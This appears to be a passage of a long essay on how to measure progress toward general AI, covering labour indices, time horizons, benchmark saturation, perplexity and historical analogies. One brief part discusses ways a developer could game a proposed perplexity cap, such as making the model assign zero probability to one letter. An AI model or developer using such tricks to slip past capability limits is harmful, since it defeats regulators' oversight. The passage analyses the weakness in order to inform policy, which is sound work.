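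An agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two pieces of work and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. In the 2025 tests, each comparison took about 11 minutes, and the judges agreed 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that companies can't train their models on them.

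| Agent | Date | Jobs done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 41.3% |

The later scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The best score more than doubled from one version of Fable to the next, so a trend line drawn a few months earlier would have been badly wrong.

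In 2025 many of the failures were crude. Some agents handed in files that wouldn't open, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Manus, the best of them, succeeded on six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2 percent of the money for 2.5 percent of the jobs, because the jobs it could do were mostly cheap. Anthropic's page doesn't give the value of the jobs Fable 5.2 completed, so its share of the money may also be lower than its 41 percent share of the jobs.

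A pass rate doesn't count near misses, so Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare the work of two agents at a time and say which came closer to passing. The resulting ratings were 1,000 for the professionals and 509 for Manus. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, even though all of them failed almost every job. In 2025 these ratings were probably a better guide to progress than pass rates, because a pass rate between 1 and 3 percent depends on a handful of projects.

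The index excludes physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client (such as tutoring), and jobs that require a team (such as project management). An agent could therefore complete every project in it and still be worse than people at a lot of paid work.

### What the failures cost

A success rate of 41.3 percent can still save a business money if attempts are cheap enough. We can calculate how cheap they must be the same way ALPAC worked out whether poor translations were worth reading.

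Suppose a company has many jobs that a freelancer would do for $600 each, which is about average for the Remote Labor Index. It gives every job to an agent first, checks the result, and pays a freelancer to redo the failures. If a share p of the jobs succeed, and the agent and the checking together cost c dollars per job, then

average cost per job = c + 600 × (1 − p)

This is less than $600 only if c is less than 600p. That limit is $15 per job at the 2025 success rate (600 × 0.025) and about $248 at the 2026 rate (600 × 0.413).

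The calculation assumes that:

- the agent is as likely to succeed at expensive jobs as at cheap ones
- the checker catches every failure
- a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the agent and the checking, not even a delay

In 2025, using the agent would have lost money even if running it had been free, because checking alone would have used up the allowance. Three judges spending 11.4 minutes each take about 34 minutes per job, which costs $28.50 at $50 an hour.

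At 41.3 percent, with the same checking, the company would break even if it spent about $219 per job on the agent. Fable 5.2 costs $8 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) it reads and $40 for every million it writes. If a job required it to read 10 million tokens and write 2 million, the agent would cost $160 and the company would save about $59.

That saving could easily disappear, because the judges had the professional's finished version to compare with, and a real client wouldn't. If checking without that version took two hours, at a cost of $100, the company would lose about $12 per job. If the checker also missed a failure in 5 percent of jobs, and each one cost the company $1,000 more than redoing the job would have, the average cost of a job would rise by another $50.

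Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when each is done by the cheapest method that works, whether a person or an agent. But this leaves out the cost of the agent's failed attempts, as if the buyer knew beforehand which jobs to give it. If an agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds at 41 of 100 jobs priced at $600 each, autoflation is about 40 percent. If the buyer has to try the agent on every job and spend $100 checking each result, the saving is only about 23 percent.

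### Tests that run out

Common task evaluations, the method behind most benchmarks, are cheap to run and easy to compare, but they don't stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the history of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions published in 2020. Guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

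The same has happened with newer and much harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at the launch that general AI had arrived.

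On the Remote Labor Index, the same model failed almost four jobs in five. The exam scores are accurate, but they are weak proxies for the ability to do a wide range of work, since a model that solves nearly every problem in a mathematics test may still be unable to produce a usable floor plan. They are also no longer much use for comparing the best models, which already score close to the maximum.

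The scoring method can change which model comes out ahead. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Anthropic's page lists Fable 5.2 ahead of Opus 5.5, 66.1 percent to 61.2 percent, when graders use a checklist. When the models are scored by comparing them with each other, Opus 5.5 leads, 1,800 points to 1,785.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum score. This measure, a model's *time horizon*, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself finish such tasks in much less than two hours.

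METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives more of the details. The calculation has three steps:

1. *Time people.* Experts attempt each task, with extra pay for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours.
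2. *Test the model.* The model attempts the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous limit on how much it can write.
3. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100 percent for short tasks to near zero for long ones. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d))

where d is the number of times you would have to double the length of the task to reach the horizon, and b describes how steeply the curve falls. For a task longer than the horizon, d is negative. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6. Its chance of success is about 65 percent on a one-hour task and 35 percent on a four-hour task. To have an 80 percent chance, it needs tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A manager who wants dependable work would care more about the 24 minutes than about the two hours.

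In the original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, both from early 2025. If the doubling continued at that rate, a model released at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of around 14 hours. METR updates its figures periodically and skips some models.

Long horizons are also hard to measure because someone has to do the tasks first to show how long they take. Experts in the original study had at most eight hours for each task, so longer tasks couldn't be timed this way. METR leaves out the people who failed, too. If two experts take six hours each to finish a task and three others give up, METR counts it as a six-hour task, although it may be much harder than that suggests.

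The time horizon also depends on which tasks are used. In early 2026, estimates based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's, though they had been growing at a similar pace. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single value. But it is measured mostly on software tasks, where a model can often run its program to find out whether it works, while a lawyer can't test a contract that way.

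### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't involve tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. A week later Altman and Brockman backed the idea, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

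*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the next three tokens in a document are "ship", "reached" and "port", and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, so the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 on (geometric) average. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

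Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values Pachocki gave, and the other columns follow from them if he used natural logarithms:

| Model or event | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
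|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's forecast of further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity on held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate, compared with more than three years at the older one.

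Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has advantages as a proxy for progress toward general AI. It can keep improving after models have passed every exam, and researchers don't have to decide which abilities matter. Good prediction also requires wide knowledge. In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", a reader has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

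Perplexity missed most of the progress that users saw between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ very little, while Hendrycks and colleagues' score for general AI more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Perplexity missed this progress because it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and is rewarded for its successes.

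This was one of three objections from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had drawbacks as a basis for limiting how capable AI becomes, which is what OpenAI wanted it for. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

- *It leaves out reinforcement learning.* GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable model.
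- *It is easy to game.* A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable.
- *It could make training riskier.* If only pretraining were limited, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text then makes the probability of the whole text zero and the perplexity infinite, though the model could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice such obvious tricks but worry about subtler ones. They still think a limit would be better than nothing.

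Kaplan's first objection is the most serious for measuring progress, because it applies even when everyone is honest. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much it matters by studying models that anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best downloadable models (with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts we can assume the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, perplexity misses about half of their progress.

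Perplexity can also favor a less accurate model. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 90 percent nine times out of ten, but only 0.01 percent the tenth time. Its log-perplexity is about 1.02. A second model always gives the correct token 40 percent and a wrong one 60 percent. Its top prediction is never right, yet its log-perplexity is better, at about 0.92, because it never gives the correct token a very low probability. Real models aren't this extreme, but small differences in perplexity don't necessarily mean that one model is more accurate.

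Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. If a passage carries 100 units of surprise for two equally good models, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, and the one that splits it into 90 has 1.11. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's own figures don't correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring surprise per letter instead of per token, on a common set of documents, would fix this.

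### Right once or right every time

Most tests measure how often a model is right on one attempt at one question, but a long job requires it to be right many times in a row.

Even small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete five steps without a mistake 86 percent of the time, but twenty steps only 54 percent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes, which is how people finish long jobs. But it shows why a model with nearly perfect exam scores can still fail at a job that takes a professional several days.

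In 2025 many AI agents could not check their work and fix their mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that this caused many of the agents' failures on freelance jobs. The problem was worst in fields such as architecture and game development, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

### Problems nobody had solved

Some of the strongest evidence comes from previously unsolved problems. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki calls some of the company's recent mathematical results groundbreaking.

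When a model solves an open problem, the result is much better evidence of ability than the Georgetown-IBM translations were, even though the company announces it much like a demonstration and it gets similar publicity. The builders of the Georgetown-IBM system chose the sentences it translated, whereas other people chose the open problem years earlier, so the model's builders couldn't make it easier. Nobody knew the answer, so the model can't have memorized it. Anyone with the right training can check the proof without trusting the company or seeing how the model works.

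AI developers still choose which successes to announce. If a company tries a thousand open problems and solves three, the public hears only about the three. Those successes are real, but someone with a particular problem would also want to know the success rate, which remains unknown. A list of problems fixed in advance would help. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* proposes testing models on unsolved problems and mentions two collections, a set of open problems in FrontierMath and a project called First Proof.

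Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI models, because a computer can often check whether a proof is valid. A model can therefore try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones. In 1956, John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if it had a test like this for proposed solutions. Most work has no such test, so a model that can solve a famous mathematical problem might still write a poor marketing plan, because it can't check which of its drafts is good.

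Solving open problems is strong evidence that AI can do original intellectual work at the highest level, but it gives little indication of how many other things AI can do.

### Does any measure have a threshold?

Physicists derived the fusion threshold from theory decades before a machine came close to it. To set a comparable threshold for general AI, someone would have to show that a certain test score means a system can do the full range of human intellectual work.

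Perplexity has come closest to having a theory of this kind. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an approach that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed in 2023. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token provides a little evidence, depending on how far the model's log-perplexity is above the lowest value that any predictor could reach. The smaller that gap, the longer the model can pass as a person.

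Suppose the judge decides only when the odds reach 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so if the gap is 0.01 per token, the judge needs roughly 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300 tokens. For a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens to go undetected, the model would need a gap of about 0.0003 or less. Like Lawson's threshold, this one is derived from what the goal requires.

Measuring progress by how well models predict human writing has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows how predictable human writing is, so nobody knows the lowest possible prediction error or how far models are from it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki listed this "unknown floor" among the problems with his own proposal. Second, the measure's threshold is for imitating people, which may be much harder than doing useful work. Liu estimated that training a model to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years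 of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, models were producing important new mathematics for a tiny fraction of that.

Without a theory, people can only note the perplexity at which each ability appeared in past models. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted those levels. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a prediction that could turn out wrong, but "further transformative capabilities" could describe almost anything. Altman and Brockman, who want to use perplexity to set limits, didn't say where the first limit should be.

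Time horizons don't have a natural stopping point either. One possible threshold for calling a system general is a horizon of a working month, about 167 hours. Reaching it from 14 hours would take between three and four more doublings, or about two years at the original pace. But that threshold is arbitrary, since some human projects take years, and a system with a one-month horizon in software might have a one-hour horizon in another field.

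The Remote Labor Index looks more promising, because OpenAI's Charter defines general AI by "most economically valuable work". The threshold could be completing more than half of the projects, or earning more than half of the money. For that to work, the index would have to include the physical and collaborative work it now leaves out, or the definition would have to exclude it, and people would have to accept a bare majority as enough. Fable 5.2 needs to complete only about 20 more projects to pass half, and those 20 seem unlikely to make the difference between a system that is general AI and one that isn't.

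## How far do the historical cases apply to general AI?

The historical cases give good reason to distrust forecasts based on a striking early success, but much less reason to think that general AI is far away. Current systems differ from the earlier ones in at least one important way, the range of things a single system can do.

### The first-step argument

The argument for applying the historical cases to general AI is that people have repeatedly treated success on selected tasks as a step toward the whole goal. Dostert did so in 1954, when he compared about sixty translated sentences to the Wright brothers' first flights. Bar-Hillel called this the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the criticism to AI in general. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the mistaken belief that "we have been inching along a continuum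 at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is obviously going to fail because we know how far away the moon is. At the top of a 40-meter tree, it has covered about one ten-millionth of the distance, and a taller tree wouldn't help much. Fusion researchers can use the triple product to estimate how far they are from their goal. AI researchers have no comparable measure, so they don't know whether general AI is close or far beyond the reach of their current methods. The analogy shows that progress alone proves little about whether they will reach general AI, but it doesn't show that they can't.

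Many AI researchers scorned the criticism Dreyfus set out in his 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for supposedly arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. (In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people.) But Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found the report largely correct about the methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods. Bar-Hillel had overreached in much the same way about translation.

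Mitchell revived the argument in 2021, listing self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. Conversational companions are now common. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, though there are far fewer than the 10 million self-driving cars predicted for 2020 in one headline. Housekeeping robots are still rare.

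She also gave three examples of systems that people had hailed as first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Deep Blue and Watson fit her argument well, since today's general-purpose systems owe little to either. GPT-3 does not fit it well, because OpenAI built ChatGPT by developing the same approach, and GPT-3's successors can do far more kinds of work. Whether or not those successors lead to general AI, GPT-3 was a first step toward much broader systems. In 2021 nobody could have known this from GPT-3's test scores alone, so Mitchell was right that the inference was weak, even where its conclusion turned out well.

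Another of her examples was transfer, the ability to use what was learned in a new situation. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the interviewer reminded her of an older program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to start again if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Mitchell replied that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a model "trained on everything". Such a model may not need to transfer a skill if its training already included something similar. She also said she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could get so far.

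### What the sceptics argue now

Sceptics in 2025 and 2026 mostly grant that AI systems are impressive, but argue that success on tests is poor evidence of general ability, because the same system can fail unexpectedly at something similar. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis, but models did much worse on problems that included irrelevant details like this.

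Examples like this date quickly, because companies can fix a known weakness. Mitchell's point about jobs is more durable. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Reading a scan is one task, but the job also includes deciding how tasks fit together and what to do when something unexpected happens. AI agents now succeed more often at whole freelance projects, which partly weakens this objection, but those projects came with complete instructions and no client to talk to.

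Other sceptics care more about how a system reaches its answers. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a 2026 essay in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that by reasonable standards general AI already exists. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that different processes can produce the same behavior. They cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to hold back, while the models gave confident answers.

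That difference would matter to anyone relying on the ratings, and it shows why agreement on easy cases isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a machine has to reason as people do. If a model learned to hold back in the right cases, few users would mind how it did it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also play down AI solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of the problems were merely obscure. AI has since solved much better-known ones, which weakens that part of their case.

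Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go much further and argue that general AI is impossible. Their reasoning depends on *ergodicity*, a property of processes in which one case followed for a long time behaves like the average of many cases. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90, and over many rounds almost every player loses money.

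Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings also lack ergodicity, so no collection of past data can prepare a machine for what comes next. But people also have only the past to learn from, and if they can cope with new situations, the lack of ergodicity can't by itself make that impossible. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody can build an adequate model of the brain, but most definitions of general AI require the same abilities as people have, not a copy of the brain. They had made a similar argument about dialogue in an earlier paper, and machines now handle dialogue well enough for millions of people to use them daily.

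Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption, often shared by optimists and sceptics, that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. On their view, neither the kiwi mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. This seems right, but it makes the first-step argument harder to apply in either direction, because there is no single scale on which a system could be near the beginning or the end.

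### Sales, breadth and private money

The historical cases may not apply to general AI because the earlier programs depended on governments and had little to sell, whereas today's systems have paying customers, improve at many things at once, and attract enormous private investment. But some of these differences are less new than they look.

Machine translation had satisfied users too, such as the scientists at Oak Ridge, and organizations used SYSTRAN for decades. The expert systems of the 1980s are a closer parallel because companies bought them widely. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in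 1980 to billions in 1988, and then investment fell. Many of the programs did their jobs, but R1 was never going to develop into a general intelligence.

Satisfied customers show that a product is worth buying, but neither they nor private investment show that its method leads to the larger goal. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that the current investment is a bubble and points out that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 percent in six months. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. On November 13 he wrote that Anthropic would be lucky to go public at a value of $1.5 trillion. Six days later it ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Marcus could still be right about the bubble, but a crash would not show that the research had stalled.

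The best-supported difference between the historical cases and general AI is breadth. R1 configured computers, and Harpy recognized spoken requests for documents. Improving either one at its task did not make it better at other tasks. A current language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and a new version is usually better at most of these. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the length of task AI can complete has grown at broadly similar rates in nine areas, and no program in the earlier cases had a comparable record.

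Even so, the nine rising measures are not independent evidence. They could all rise through progress in one group of related abilities, even if others did not improve. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that current tests concentrate on abilities AI has already mastered and largely neglect others, including lifelong learning, memory for events, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

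The tests can also be faulty. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which would have lowered the model's score. OpenAI also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which would have raised their scores. Such errors make individual scores unreliable, but they can hardly explain why models have improved at so many kinds of work, including problems that nobody had solved before.

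### Is general AI further away than fusion?

A forum post, *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, makes an unusually explicit comparison between general AI and an earlier program. It dates from before ITER gave up its 2035 target. Its argument has three premises:

| Premise | Fusion, according to the post | General AI, according to the post | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Scientists fully understand the underlying laws | Nobody agrees on the underlying rules | Still largely true |
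| Blueprint | All scientists agree that the existing design will work | Most think existing designs won't work at any size | No agreement about either |
| Funding | Tens of billions of dollars | Tens of millions for the largest projects | Reversed |

The premise about physics has held up best, since AI researchers still have no theory comparable to the one behind the triple product. But knowing the physics doesn't mean the goal is close. Laser fusion researchers' early estimate of the energy they would need was far too low. A theory also isn't always necessary, since people developed the first vaccine without one.

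The premise about a blueprint was already doubtful when the post appeared. One reader replied that scientists did not agree that tokamaks would supply practically useful energy. The poster answered that about 99 percent of people who had studied the subject probably thought a tokamak could release more energy than it consumed. That is a much weaker claim, and no tokamak has yet released more energy than it consumed. The poster also gave ITER less than an even chance of doing so by 2035. This doubt was justified, because ITER now doesn't plan to start using tritium fuel until 2039.

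It is no longer safe to claim that most experts reject the existing designs for general AI. Chen and colleagues think the goal has already been reached. By contrast, a second forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that its author thinks larger models won't solve, including continual learning, hierarchical planning and reliability. If the post is right, general AI has no blueprint, although it isn't clear that each of the six problems needs a separate breakthrough.

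The funding premise has failed completely. Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, nearly half the official cost of ITER. By the post's reasoning, this spending should now count in AI's favor, but that would be a weak argument because even fully funded fusion machines missed their target dates.

Readers also disagreed about which field had the worse forecasts. One said AI experts usually expect progress to take longer than it does. Another said people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since the nineteenth century. There is evidence for both views. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* finds that text generation and coding advanced faster than the surveyed experts predicted, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly.

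The most useful reply was about a railway network that engineers planned in Hitler's Germany, with rails three meters apart, twice the usual width. The physics was known and the design was straightforward, but nobody built it. Meanwhile, people got smartphones, which nobody had planned. The three premises don't cover whether anyone still wants a technology by the time it is possible, or whether another invention makes it easier to build.

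### Which past programs should count?

One natural way to use history is to ask how often programs like general AI research have succeeded. The answer depends on which programs count as similar, a difficulty forecasters call the *reference-class problem*. The goals already described can illustrate it: human-quality translation, dictation, strong Go play, fusion power, the nuclear-powered airplane and weaker hurricanes.

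With so few cases, a raw percentage would be misleading, because three successes out of three would imply certainty. A common correction is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If s of n past programs succeeded, the estimated chance for the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

| Which cases count, and as what | Successes | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| All six goals, counting any that people eventually reached | 3 of 6 | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
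| Only the three AI goals, counted the same way | 3 of 3 | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| All six goals, counting only those that the early government programs reached themselves | 0 of 6 | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |

Sceptics and optimists could both fairly cite this table. The three AI goals are the most similar to general AI, but they are much narrower and hardly independent of one another. The figures also don't include dates, which are usually what people argue about.

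Selective coverage makes the problem worse. Suppose that 100 ambitious programs ended, half of them in failure, and historians wrote about 20 of the failures and 5 of the successes. Readers would see a failure rate of 80 percent. People remember the Fifth Generation project partly because it made grand promises and ended in anticlimax. A single case can also be classified in several ways. Garvey, for instance, draws lessons from the project about competition between countries, which have little to do with whether its technical goals were sensible.

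Muehlhauser's study shows how much the remembered history of AI can differ from the record. He checked the original sources for many old predictions and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some famous quotations are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained plain mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

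Other quotations have lost their context. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", a line Mitchell quotes in both of her essays. Muehlhauser notes that Simon expected people to keep some jobs, because the economy would use machines where their advantage was greatest. This defense is only partly convincing, because Simon was explaining why employers might still hire people even if machines could do everything. His technical forecast was still as bold as the quotation suggests.

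Simon and Minsky were not typical either. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Only 27 percent expected it within 20 years, and another 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 percent, thought it would take longer, and they may still be right. Some outsiders were skeptical too. At a 1961 panel, after Minsky had offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

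The excitement about AI in the 1980s was mostly about expert systems for particular jobs. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. So the common story of repeated promises of general AI, each followed by failure, seems to rest mainly on one early wave of promises.

The collection of forecasts available to Muehlhauser was also narrow. Of its 65 predictions, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reached a similar result for other fields, partly because old forecasts were often too vague to score.

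He also asked what he would have believed in the 1950s and 1960s. He might well have shared the optimists' hopes if he had studied for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to them, but he thinks he would probably have sided with the doubters after more than 40 hours. He admits that this is hard to know in hindsight. Still, looking closely at what the programs could do was probably a better guide than any success rate for past technologies.

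### Can a distant goal mislead researchers?

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that aiming directly at an ambitious goal often makes it harder to reach, because the necessary intermediate steps don't resemble the goal.

Their best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a set of simple shapes, the visitor picked one or more, and a program produced slightly altered offspring. After repeating this, the visitor could publish the result for others to continue from. Stanley started with a picture that looked like an alien's face, noticed that its eyes were turning into wheels, and ended up with a car he had not been trying to make.

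Brian Woolley and Stanley (2011) then had a computer try to breed some of the site's pictures as set targets. The program kept the offspring that looked most like the target, and it usually failed on the more complex pictures. An alien's face doesn't look much like a car, so a program selecting for resemblance to a car would have discarded it.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) found the same problem in a simulated maze. When a program favored robots that ended up nearer the exit, only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. Distance to the exit was a proxy measure that improved even as robots went the wrong way, into dead ends near the exit where they got stuck. When the program favored robots that went somewhere new, 39 of 40 runs solved the maze.

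Some of the history fits this well. Neural networks, for example, came to depend on graphics chips, which were developed for computer games. A funder in 1966 who wanted computers that could hold a conversation would have had no reason to pay for better games.

But picture breeding is a very forgiving kind of research, because each attempt takes a few seconds, any attractive picture counts as a success, and nobody needs a particular picture. An agency that needs Russian articles translated into English can't settle for an interesting discovery about something else. Stanley and Lehman accept that planning works for modest goals whose intermediate steps people already know. They can explain Apollo this way, since rockets already existed in 1961.

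Laser fusion is a harder case for them. It is difficult to believe anyone would have aimed 192 laser beams at a tiny fuel capsule by following whatever looked interesting. From the goal of ignition, the designers could work out what to build and, after each failure, how far they still had to go. They were like a robot with a map of the maze, because they could tell from the physics which way to go.

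The goal of general AI has evidently not prevented progress, even though researchers working toward it have no such map and, by this reasoning, it should mislead them. OpenAI was aiming at general AI when it trained its GPT models, and that broad aim gave it a reason to build larger general-purpose models before anyone had a particular use for them. The goal's vagueness may have helped because it excluded so little. It let OpenAI keep pursuing a method that had surprised people, much as Stanley did when he saw wheels in the alien's eyes.
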